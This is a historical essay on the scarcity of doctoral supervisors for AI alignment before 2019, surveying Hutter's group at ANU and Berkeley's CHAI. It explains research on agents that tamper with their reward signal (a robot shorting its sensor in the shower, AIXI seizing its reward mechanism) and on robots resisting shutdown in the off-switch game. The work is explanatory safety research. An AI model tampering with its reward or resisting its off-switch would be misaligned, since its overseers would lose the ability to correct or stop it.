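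Some researchers also saw talk of superintelligence as a distraction from harms that AI was already causing. Funding, public attention and students are limited, and a student who spends six years on a hypothetical machine has less time to study software that discriminates against people today. Bengio's choices in those years fit this view. He worked on bias in AI and on applications in medicine and climate, and took part in the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018.

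The argument that present problems such as discrimination should come first works better for a government than for a thesis advisor. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes a US government report from October 2016, which accepted that harmful superintelligence deserved some attention but said that "these concerns should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". That is a reasonable way to set national priorities, and it leaves room for a few dissertations. Professors already supervised many theses that did nothing about discrimination, such as those on computer games.

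### What a willing professor lacked

A professor who found Russell convincing in 2014 would still have had trouble supervising a thesis on alignment. Lack of technical skill was probably the smallest obstacle. Leike said in 2018 that anyone who could do machine learning research already had the skills for AI safety research, because the problems required the same tools. He made an exception for MIRI's work, which he thought better suited to someone with a PhD in logic.

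Many professors probably knew little about the problem. A third of respondents to the 2016 survey had thought only a little or very little about when machines would surpass human workers, and Krueger's colleagues in Montreal had rarely considered what would happen after that. Someone new to these questions would have struggled to tell a promising alignment idea from one that others had already found inadequate.

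Measurement was a bigger difficulty. Every entrant in the ImageNet image recognition contest worked on the same pictures and received an error rate, so a committee could see at once whether a student's method was an advance. Alignment had few such agreed tests. Even in 2018, when Leike mentioned the problem of building agents that avoid unnecessary side effects, he added, "and what does that even mean?" Before a student could report progress on side effects, somebody had to define them and persuade reviewers to accept the definition, which can be a thesis in itself, though a risky one.

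Researchers also had few obvious places to publish alignment work. According to Krueger, the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine learning conference took place in 2016. A workshop paper usually counts for less than a main-conference paper, so the workshop probably helped the subject's standing more than a student's chances of getting an academic job.

Funding for alignment research was scarce. Most of the known grants set aside for alignment before 2019 came from private donors, and even Stuart Russell depended on them. Public agencies had no well-known grant program specifically for alignment.

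Supervisors did appear to some extent as such obstacles went away, after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was published in 2016 and larger grants began in 2017, as we would expect if the obstacles had been decisive. But the same events also made the subject more respectable, so a professor who came forward in 2017 may have been waiting for funding or for the subject to become acceptable.

### Professors leaving for industry

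As interest in alignment grew, companies were hiring away machine learning professors. Gofman and Jin (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 full or partial departures of AI faculty from universities between 2004 and 2018, about 14 a year. Of these professors, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups.

Pay was one reason. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers through US census records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Earnings for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while top academic salaries rose only from $301,000 to $392,000.

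Students still wanted to enter the field. Krueger was surprised that Montreal admitted him in 2013, when only a handful of groups worked on deep learning, and he says the field became much more competitive soon afterwards. Gofman and Jin counted how many winners of prestigious AI fellowships enrolled at each university, and found no sign that faculty departures made it harder to attract talented doctoral students. Their count reflects the quality of the students who enrolled, but doesn't measure how many applicants the remaining professors turned away. It probably did become harder to get in, but none of these sources measure how much harder.

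The totals overstate how much supervision universities lost to these departures. According to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), many leading company labs, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta's, used to let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time so they could continue training graduate students. Gofman and Jin's count of 211 departures includes such partial departures.

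Professors leaving for industry would have reduced the supply of advisors for every machine learning topic. If one professor in ten leaves, students of computer vision and students of alignment both lose a tenth of their potential advisors. The departures therefore cannot explain why so many more professors would supervise a related machine learning thesis than one openly about alignment. The timing doesn't fit either, since moves to industry sped up around 2017 but Critch remembered the shortage from about 2014.

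Scarcity could still have made other disadvantages worse. A professor with one place to fill is more likely than a professor with ten to pass over an unusual project for a student whose topic fits the current grant. Chance also matters more in a small group. If only three professors in the world will supervise a subject, one resignation removes a third of them.

### How many students wanted to do this?

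Perhaps professors refused few alignment students because few approached them. Krueger believes he was the second person to enter AI research largely out of worry about human extinction. This is only his impression, and he could easily have missed people elsewhere, but he spent years looking for allies and would probably have noticed if there had been many.

No one seems to have counted the students who wanted to write about alignment, and the size of the shortage depends heavily on that number. Suppose ten of the 30 or so people in Benjamin Todd's estimate for 2017 were doctoral students, and for each of them three others had wanted to do the same but failed. That makes forty people, or about seven a year over a six-year PhD. Ten willing professors could have supervised that many. If ten others had failed for every student who succeeded, the total would be 110, or about eighteen a year,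 and most would have had no supervisor. Nothing in the record rules out either figure.

The best-known statement that technical AI safety was limited by a lack of people rather than money is Leike's March 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris. He said the talent gap was "so much larger than the funding gap" that he would not worry about putting more money into the area. His team at DeepMind wanted to hire people with a machine learning PhD or equivalent experience, but too few of them were excited about safety.

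The shortage Leike described could itself have come from a lack of supervisors. He was talking about people who came out of doctoral programs, and there would be fewer of them if professors had turned applicants away five years earlier, so his account does not show that alignment lacked students more than supervisors. He was also recruiting for a company, in a market where, as he put it, lots of people wanted to throw money at anyone with a machine learning PhD. A laboratory could fail to fill its posts in the same year that students failed to find advisors.

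Leike's advice may have reduced the number of requests for alignment supervision. In 2018 he still thought people tended to switch to safety too early. Students who followed his plan to build research skills before turning to safety applied with ordinary machine learning topics, so professors had no alignment proposal to accept or reject. Critch's 2016 offer to find advisors for Berkeley students also suggests he did not expect more requests than he could handle.

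Some students probably also kept quiet because they expected a bad reception, as Krueger did in his first months in Montreal. Anyone who heard colleagues laugh at the subject could guess that a thesis proposal on it would probably be turned down.

### How far the evidence separates the explanations

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round is the closest thing to an experiment, because it offered professors money for safety research without students having to ask them. Computer science professors led sixteen of the research projects, but only Russell's was about alignment in the strict sense. So many professors would probably not have attached their names to the subject if they had found all of it disreputable, but more of them should have proposed alignment projects if money was all they lacked. The result is consistent with professors being willing to take safety money but preferring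 to spend it on questions close to their existing work. However, nobody has published the unsuccessful applications, and the grants were small, so a larger or longer program might have drawn different proposals.

The 2016 survey supports a similar reading, since most respondents accepted that Russell had found a real problem but ranked it below their other work. Low priority therefore explains the shortage better than hostility does, at least by the middle of the decade. The evidence for the years before 2014 is much thinner. Krueger's recollections suggest that professors and students alike had barely considered the subject, so professors would have had few proposals to refuse.

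The effect of faculty priorities is hard to separate from that of the lack of benchmarks, venues and grants, because each helped to produce the other. Professors who ranked alignment low did not organise workshops or write benchmarks for it, and without those the subject still looked like a poor use of a student's time. The least certain factor is how many students asked to work on alignment. A department that kept its applicants' research statements from 2012 to 2018 could still find out how many mentioned the subject and how many of those applicants it admitted.

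## Who supervised alignment theses before Berkeley had a center?

Marcus Hutter supervised doctoral students who worked on alignment at ANU when most professors lacked the benchmarks, money and background to do so. He needed less of these because his own research was about ideal agents, more capable than any person, and students could prove theorems about such agents without data or a computing budget. Theses and papers document the group's research well, but there is less evidence about what it was like to be supervised there, and most of it comes from one student.

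### An ideal agent

From 2000 onwards Hutter developed the theory of AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that could learn to act in any environment a computer program could simulate. AIXI starts with no information about its environment. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives short programs more weight than long ones, drops those its observations contradict, and picks the action with the highest expected reward across the programs that remain.

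To state this formally, let *K*(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates an environment ν. AIXI gives ν a starting weight of 2^(−*K*(ν)), so each extra bit halves the weight. Let *h* be the history of actions, observations and rewards so far, and let ν(*h*) be the probability that ν would have produced those observations and rewards in response to those actions. Finally, let *V*(ν, π, *h*) be the total future reward that the agent can expect in ν if it follows a policy π from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less. AIXI follows the policy that maximises this sum over all computable environments:

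Σ 2^(−*K*(ν)) × ν(*h*) × *V*(ν, π, *h*)

Suppose only two environments fit the history, equally well, and their programs are 10 and 12 bits long. The shorter one gets four times the weight, or 80% against 20%. Action A earns 1 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other, while action B earns nothing in the simpler one and 3 in the other. A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.6, so AIXI picks A. If B earned 5, it would be worth 1.0 and AIXI would pick B.

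Nobody can run AIXI, because no algorithm can compute all its weights. Leike's thesis under Hutter, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), treats AIXI as a description of strong AI that leaves out the engineering, not as a plan for building one.

Alignment questions come up almost at once in this theory. The formula contains a reward but nothing about what the designers wanted the reward to measure. AIXI would seize control of the mechanism that delivers its reward if it could get more reward that way. Hutter had discussed this possibility in a 2005 book, which *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cited as earlier work on the problem. A student who asked how to stop an agent from tampering with its reward was therefore asking about the group's main object of study, and did not need to present the question as something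 else.

The theory also helped answer the complaint that alignment was too speculative to study. Hibbard (2014) argued that researchers could use equations to define the behaviour of future AI systems, identify harmful behaviour before the systems were built, and propose designs that avoid it. An examiner can check a proof about AIXI without predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

Hutter's students probably also risked less damage to their reputations. According to Leike, serious AI researchers had avoided discussing human-level AI for decades, leaving the subject mostly to crackpots. A group that worked on universal AI had already accepted the association with crackpots, so a student who brought up superintelligence added little to it.

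By 2018 the group was using the field's vocabulary in its titles. Everitt and Hutter circulated a draft called *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners* that April, and Everitt, Lea and Hutter published their *AGI Safety Literature Review* in May. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Tom Everitt, MSc*, a biography from his student days, gives his speciality as AI safety, which it explains as how people can safely use AI with greater-than-human intelligence.

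### What Leike proved

Leike's thesis is about what an agent can learn when the usual simplifying assumptions of reinforcement learning don't hold. His agents cannot see everything relevant at once, their world may have infinitely many states, and some of their mistakes are permanent. Unlike an agent that loses an Atari game and can start again, a robot that drives off a cliff may never be able to learn from the mistake.

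Several of Leike's results exposed weaknesses in AIXI, which his supervisor had invented. AIXI's starting weights depend on the lengths of programs, which in turn depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. Leike showed that an unlucky choice can ruin the agent. For example, a "dogmatic" set of weights makes the agent nearly certain that any departure from some routine will lead to zero reward forever. Suppose the routine earns 0.1 per step and an alternative would earn 1, but the agent is 99% sure that the alternative leads to zero reward. It then expects only 0.01 per step from the alternative, so it sticks to the routine and never discovers that it was wrong.

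Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike proved that every policy has this property when the environments include all computable ones. If two policies ever act differently, each does better than the other in some environment that rewards its choice and punishes the other's. Leike concluded that no known result showed AIXI to be the best agent in any objective and non-trivial sense.

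Leike obtained a more positive result for Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as though that environment were the real one, and then picks again. He proved that the expected gap between this agent's future reward and that of the best policy shrinks to zero over time. This guarantee is limited because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its present position. A robot at the bottom of the cliff satisfies the guarantee, since no policy could earn it anything more. To show that the agent loses little compared with a policy that was optimal from the start, Leike had to assume that it can always recover from its mistakes, which rules out the accidents that matter most for safety.

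The last main result is about several agents learning about each other. Each has to give some initial weight to the policies the others actually follow. This is difficult for AIXI, which considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so it cannot consider an environment that contains another AIXI. Leike used a mathematical device that Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano had described in 2015 to define a class of environments that can contain agents reasoning about that same class. Agents in it that use Thompson sampling eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them could gain much by changing its policy alone. They need not cooperate, because constant betrayal is also an equilibrium in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

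Little of this is directly about safety, and none of the eight chapter titles includes the word. The introduction mentions wireheading, in which an agent takes over its own reward mechanism, and Leike expected it to become a bigger problem as agents became more capable. But he did say near the start that his goal was to understand strong AI, not to make AI more capable.

He made the case for alignment in the conclusion, writing that researchers did not know how to give strong AI human values "even in theory" and that a formal theory was essential if AI posed an existential risk. He compared his work to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on chess, which described a program far too slow to run but contained the main idea behind Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Whether the theory of AIXI will prove as useful is a matter of judgement, but the examiners could accept every theorem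 in the thesis without agreeing with him.

### Everitt and the broken sensor

Everitt's thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, is usually dated 2018, though ProQuest's catalogue gives 2019. In 2017, while still at ANU, he published work on reward corruption with Hutter and three DeepMind researchers. That work is a good example of the group's alignment research.

In this work, the true reward is what the designers want the agent to maximise, and the observed reward is the number that reaches it. Corruption is any difference between them, whatever the cause. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that the sensor reports the maximum. With some illustrative numbers:

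| What the robot does | Observed reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stands in the shower | 1 | 0 |

Over 100 steps, the robot observes a total reward of 90 in the kitchen and 100 in the shower, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to stand in the shower. Its true reward is then zero instead of 90. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the shower produces the same error every time and so the error doesn't average out as random sensor errors do.

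A cleverer robot might suspect the shower's sensor, but the impossibility result shows that suspicion alone is not enough. In a hypothetical mirror world, the true reward of every state is 1 minus its value in the table. Cleaning the kitchen is worth 0.1 there, standing in the shower is worth 1, and the kitchen sensor is the broken one. The robot observes 0.9 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower in both worlds, so it cannot tell them apart and must behave the same way in both.

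Suppose the robot earns a true reward of *G* over 100 steps in the original world, where the best possible result is 90. It falls short by 90 − *G*. In the mirror world it earns 100 − *G* out of a possible 100, so it falls short by *G*. The two shortfalls always add up to 90, so at least one is 45 or more. In general, if any true reward and any kind of corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst agent.

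That is not very surprising, as Everitt and his co-authors acknowledged, since an observed reward that could mean anything carries no information. They also proved a less obvious result. Even if the designers can guarantee that only a few states are corrupt and that high true rewards are common, an agent that reasons about corruption and tries to maximise the true reward can still do almost as badly as possible. In one construction with 100 states that might be corrupt, it loses 0.99 per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. It cannot tell which states are corrupt, so it settles on whichever observation looks best, which may be a corrupt one.

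The most promising remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is good. If at most *q* states corrupt the agent's information, and it can check each state from more than 2*q* others, a majority vote always gives the right answer. With one corrupt state, checking from three others is enough. Checking from a single state is enough if the designers know that state is safe, such as the laboratory where they built the robot.

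Everitt and his co-authors used this to compare proposals from other groups. Learning from stories about human values, or from a supervisor's careful evaluations, could meet the condition under fairly realistic assumptions. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers what a person wants from their actions, might not, because the agent mostly learns about states close to its current one. Safety researchers had disagreed at conferences about whether corrupted evidence could mislead such an agent, and the paper gives an example in which it does. But the majority vote only deals with faulty senses, so if the supervisor is mistaken about the shower, the robot will get the same wrong information in every room.

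When no such information is available, the designers can use quantilisation, a technique from Jessica Taylor of MIRI. The agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. If only a kitchen and a shower qualify, the robot picks each half the time and earns an average of 0.45 per step. It does much better with more options, because an agent choosing at random among hundreds of good states will probably miss the one broken sensor that an agent seeking the highest reward would find. The loss is at most about 0.06 per step if at most one state in a thousand is corrupt, high rewards are common, and the robot can stay in any state it likes.

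The paper also includes a version for agents that cannot stay in one place. This version requires the agent to estimate the value of every fixed policy it could follow, and Everitt and his co-authors said it was unsuitable for practical use. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence still accepted a shortened paper for its 2017 track on AI and autonomy. So Hutter's students could get alignment theory into a major AI conference, though not necessarily into the machine learning conferences that a deep learning student would have aimed for.

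### What it was like to work there

In his thesis acknowledgements, Leike called Hutter "an amazing supervisor" who had supported his unusual projects, spent countless hours on his drafts and forced him to be completely rigorous. Students seldom complain about their supervisors in print, so such praise is weak evidence. But in 2018, when he already had a job at DeepMind, Leike told Wiblin and Harris that he had really liked working with Hutter and had learned a lot from him.

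Leike also had scholarships from ANU, which he thanked for letting him follow his interests "unrestricted and without any financial worries". Hutter therefore did not have to find a grant for an unusual topic, which helps to explain how he could supervise this work for years before he received money from the Future of Life Institute in 2018. MIRI made it possible for Leike to run research workshops, and MIRI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were among the organisations that supported his travel.

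Leike also had like-minded colleagues, whom few students elsewhere could have found in their own department. He and Hutter jointly supervised the honours thesis of Daniel Filan, an undergraduate, so Leike added slightly to the supply of supervision while still a doctoral student. Mayank Daswani finished a doctorate at ANU in 2015 on reinforcement learning, with a title that didn't mention safety, and then wrote a paper with Everitt, Filan and Hutter on agents that can modify their own goals. Leike thanked Filan, Daswani and two other students for encouraging him to read more of *Less Wrong*, a forum where people discussed alignment, and *Slate Star Codex*.

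After Canberra, Leike spent about six months as a postdoc at the Future of Humanity Institute. He went because he expected to continue with theory, the focus of his doctorate, but then decided that experiments were more valuable for safety and moved to DeepMind. He told Wiblin and Harris that there was plenty of experimental work nobody had done, and that he found it harder to make progress on safety with theory.

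Everitt wrote many of his papers with Hutter, including several on safety, which suggests that Hutter was closely involved in his work. This evidence comes from Everitt's publications, not his own account, so it doesn't show what he thought of the supervision. Their April 2018 draft already lists Everitt at both DeepMind and ANU. Hutter's group continued after Everitt left. Elliot Catt began a doctorate under Hutter and Joel Veness in July 2018 and submitted the thesis *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

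### Other advisors

Professors who had supervised a thesis openly about alignment by 2018 are much harder to find outside Canberra and Berkeley. Percy Liang at Stanford is the best-documented candidate, but Jacob Steinhardt's thesis under him was about robustness. Others had a reputation for being interested in alignment, but that does not show they supervised a student working on it.

Bostrom's institute at Oxford probably did more than any other university body to make the subject known. It could give Leike a postdoc, but that did not make its researchers supervisors of computer science doctorates. Leike's 2016 list included Michael Osborne, a machine learning professor at Oxford, but that does not show that he had supervised an alignment thesis.

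Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has a stronger claim to being an early alignment advisor. He had written about wireheading by 2014, and Everitt and his co-authors cited him. In the same period, he and Kaj Sotala surveyed possible responses to the risks of advanced AI. A student who wanted to write about superintelligence would have had good reason to contact him, but his reputation as an alignment advisor rests on his own publications, not on any well-known dissertation from those years. At Cornell, Bart Selman signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, but so did many researchers who never supervised an alignment thesis.

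Some of these professors may have been willing to supervise but had no suitable applicant, which would leave the same record as if they had been unwilling.

### How much one group could do

A student who was good at training neural networks but not at proofs would have struggled in Hutter's group. Leike's thesis, for example, draws on measure theory, computability and game theory. Such a student would also have found it hard to try out the group's ideas on the best systems of the day. Leike noted that neural networks easily outperformed the practical approximations to AIXI.

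The group was also small. Leike thanked eleven fellow students by name, including undergraduates and people who did not work on safety. Between 2016 and 2018 the group produced two doctoral theses with a clear connection to alignment. Even if Hutter had accepted every suitable applicant, he could have supervised only a handful at a time, and they would have had to move to Canberra. Leike thanked a student association there for making his stay in Australia feel less isolated. He spent three months of his doctorate at the University of Alberta.

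Universities were at a greater distance from deep learning than industry was. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on universal AI (2008) in Lugano and later co-authored work on reward corruption with Everitt. DeepMind therefore had senior people who understood what Hutter's students had been doing, and both Leike and Everitt went to work there. Leike worked on the backflipping robot after he joined.

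## What did the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley change?

CHAI gave students a second place to write a thesis openly about alignment, in a department much closer to mainstream machine learning than Hutter's group was. It made less difference before 2019 than its prominence suggests, because most of its early doctoral students had come to Berkeley before it existed. The evidence is mainly published papers, the funder's account of its grant, and the center's reports and staff directory. Readers can judge the papers directly, but the funder and the center both had reasons to describe the project favourably.

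### How the center began

Stuart Russell had worked on one of the center's main ideas long before he became known for warning about AI. In 1998 he wrote about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes behaviour and infers what reward function would explain it. In 2000 he published algorithms for it with Andrew Ng, who later became sceptical of warnings about AI. Russell also co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Its 2010 edition describes a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded for picking up dirt, and so does best by dumping the same dirt and picking it up again.

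In spring 2016, Russell taught a graduate course called Human-Compatible AI with Anca Dragan, an assistant professor who worked on how robots interact with people. That August, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) describes Russell as an increasingly strong advocate of safety research. He told Conn that he hoped to find "some excellent PhD students and postdocs" and start training them.

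The grant came to about $1.1 million a year, and in total it was about sixteen times Russell's award of about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute. He also had roughly $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Open Philanthropy understood that he had committed most of the money from these three awards or soon would, and that he would not announce a center without substantial new funding. He estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, so the grant covered more than half of the first budget but only about a sixth of the later one.

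Seven other professors joined Russell as investigators or collaborators:

- Pieter Abbeel and Dragan, computer scientists at Berkeley
- Tom Griffiths, a psychologist and cognitive scientist at Berkeley
- Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern, computer scientists at Cornell
- Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja, computer scientists at the University of Michigan

Open Philanthropy wrote that Russell seemed more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any "comparably senior, mainstream academic" it knew of. Open Philanthropy had made the subject a major priority that year and was looking for people to fund, so its statement supports Critch's recollection that willing professors were hard to find. But the organization was also justifying a large grant, and was judging interest in risk rather than willingness to supervise a thesis.

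Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of its technical advisors would consider the center's reputation reasonably good. It does not seem to have published the outcome. In November 2019 it recommended another $200,000 for research by graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, and in January 2021 it renewed its support with a five-year grant, now listed at $11,955,246. The renewal doubled its support, which suggests that it had not lost confidence in the center, but doesn't show how much the center was spending in August 2018.

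### How students joined

Berkeley, not CHAI, admitted doctoral students, usually through the computer science department, and a student joined the center by working with one of its professors. One professor's entry in *Our People*, CHAI's staff directory, still includes instructions for prospective students to apply to Berkeley and mention her name.

The center had some influence over admissions because several of its professors sat on the Berkeley AI Research Lab committee that considered applicants in AI. *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) states that the committee was seeing more and more applicants who named CHAI in their statements. An applicant who wrote about alignment could therefore expect someone on the committee to recognise the subject, which was unlikely at most universities.

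Students already at Berkeley could join without applying again. They could take a course, attend the weekly seminar or start a project with one of the professors. According to Russell's report, the courses helped interest students including Smitha Milli and Jaime Fernández Fisac in the center's work.

The directory and Russell's report together identify fourteen people who were, or probably were, doctoral students with some connection to the center between 2016 and 2018:

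| Student | Years of doctorate | Advisors | Background or route to the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Shankar Sastry's lab | Collaboration with Dragan |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Dragan, Abbeel, Russell | Turned towards safety while at Berkeley |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2013–2018 | Not listed | Russell's 2016 course |
| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Dragan, Abbeel, Russell | Programming languages until his fourth year |
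| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Not listed | Philosophy, sociology and political theory |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Not listed | Theoretical computer science |
| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | Griffiths | Computational cognitive science |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2020 | Abbeel, Russell | Mathematics and computer science |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | Not listed | Machine learning at Cambridge |
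| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Not listed | A course at the center |
| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | Russell | Computer vision and planning at ANU |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Not listed | University of Chicago |
| Daniel Filan | Not listed | Russell | Alignment research with Hutter |
| Lawrence Chan | Not listed | Dragan, Russell | Machine learning for forecasting |

The list may leave out students who left without a directory entry. It also includes some whose research was only loosely related to alignment. Gates, for example, did a doctorate in neuroscience and worked on two projects related to the center's mission.

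Eight of the fourteen started in 2016 or earlier, so they had applied to Berkeley before the center opened. Only Gleave, Milli, Toyer and Hendrycks, and perhaps Filan and Chan, could have applied because of it. None of the first four finished before 2022, when Milli and Hendrycks did.

Hadfield-Menell and Shah are the clearest cases of people moving into alignment. Hadfield-Menell came to Berkeley in 2013 after a master's at MIT, and according to a profile in CHAI's *Spotlights* from his fourth year, his research turned towards AI safety while he was there. Shah spent three years on programming languages, working with Ras Bodik on software that writes programs automatically. He moved to CHAI in autumn 2017 because he had become convinced that building aligned AI mattered, and he finished about three years later. In most departments, a student who changed his mind that late would have had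 to keep his topic or leave, but Shah found three new advisors on the same campus.

The evidence that a student came to Berkeley to work on alignment is strongest for Filan, who had already worked on it with Hutter in Canberra. Milli co-authored an alignment paper in May 2017, probably before her doctorate began. The directory lists what Gleave, Toyer and Hendrycks worked on, but not what they told the admissions committee.

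The directory names only one thesis, Kurutach's *Learning, Planning, and Acting with Models*, and its title doesn't suggest a connection to alignment. Papers and research summaries give a better idea of what the others studied. Hadfield-Menell worked on robots that are uncertain about their objectives. Shah worked on inferring people's preferences from the state in which they have left the world. For instance, an intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have taken care not to knock it over. Gleave studied ways to compare reward functions and showed that an opponent behaving almost at random could make a well-trained agent fail. Filan studied ways to understand how trained models work.

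Dragan and Abbeel shared the supervision of Hadfield-Menell and Shah with Russell. Adding them to the five professors counted earlier as willing to supervise an openly alignment-focused thesis by the end of 2018 gives seven, which is within the estimated range of five to ten.

### Learning a goal while helping

Hadfield-Menell and his three advisors published the center's best-known early idea two months before it opened. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) begins with two problems in using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for alignment. One is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning can infer that coffee is rewarding and start wanting it for itself, when it should want the person to have it. This is easy to fix by making the person's reward the robot's permanent objective.

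Inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person is simply doing the task as well as possible, but someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is not teaching it very well. A good teacher would show the robot where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long, and the robot would ask what the steam button does.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game between a person and a robot. It starts with a random state of the world and a random value θ, which represents what the person wants. Both players know how likely each value of θ is, but only the person knows the actual one. At every step, both observe the state, choose an action and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The world then moves to a new state. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes their expected total reward, usually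 with later rewards counting for less.

The person teaches and the robot learns because a robot that knows θ can earn more of the reward they share, even though the rules require neither.

The paper illustrates this with paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees this choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

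Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude only that θ is below 0.5. If every value of θ was equally likely beforehand, the robot's average estimate would be 0.25, and it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. The 92 staples together would be worth 46.92.

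If the person instead makes one of each, the robot can infer that the two are worth about the same and make 50 of each, worth 50, which brings the total to 51. This choice loses the person 0.02, but the information lets the robot produce about 4 more in value.

The same arithmetic gives the best rule for the person. Making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), and making two paperclips leads to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. Making one of each leads to an outcome worth 51 in total. The person should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

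Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation in which a robot watched a demonstration on a grid and then collected reward by itself from a random starting point. An ordinary expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An instructive one also visited other good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did significantly better after the instructive demonstrations. But an algorithm gave the demonstrations in place of a person, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would teach that way.

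*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the wider field, notes that to teach a robot in the best way, a person has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, and may find it easier just to do the task well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a related weakness in their method for finding the best pair of policies. It assumes that the person and robot can agree on a plan in advance, which the researchers called "clearly infeasible in reality".

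Computation was another obstacle. The researchers proved that the game can be turned into a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see everything relevant. The number of situations is the number of world states times the number of possible goals, so 100 states and 20 goals give 2,000. Solving this problem is far easier than keeping track of everything each player has seen, but it can still be very hard. In 2018, Fisac, Hadfield-Menell and others worked on faster methods in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of a robot that helps someone cook without knowing which recipe they have chosen. Fisac, Gates and their colleagues also replaced the perfectly rational person with one who tries to teach the robot, and had the robot take this into account.

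For students, the form of this work mattered as much as its conclusions. It had definitions, theorems and an experiment that a committee could check, and it appeared at the NIPS conference in 2016. The researchers thanked CHAI, the Future of Life Institute and a DARPA program on simplifying complexity in scientific discovery for funding, so some public money reached alignment research through a program with a different stated purpose. Hadfield-Menell also had a National Science Foundation fellowship, which made him cheaper to supervise.

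### The off-switch game

The same four researchers then studied whether a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to resist because it cannot achieve that goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is.

The robot has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

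Suppose the robot estimates that its action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the robot instead defers to a person who always judges correctly which case is real, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is better than acting at once or shutting down, which is worth 0.

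The theorem behind this example covers any belief the robot might have. If the person always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Its advantage over the next best option is the smaller of the expected benefit the robot would lose by shutting down (0.6 × 10 = 6) and the expected harm the person would prevent (0.4 × 20 = 8), so here it is 6.

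Waiting is worthwhile for the robot because the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to shut itself down.

An obvious objection is that people make mistakes. The table shows what happens if the person makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time, for robots with different degrees of confidence:

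| Robot's belief about the action | Act at once | Shut down | Defer, person always right | Defer, person wrong 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 2.5 |
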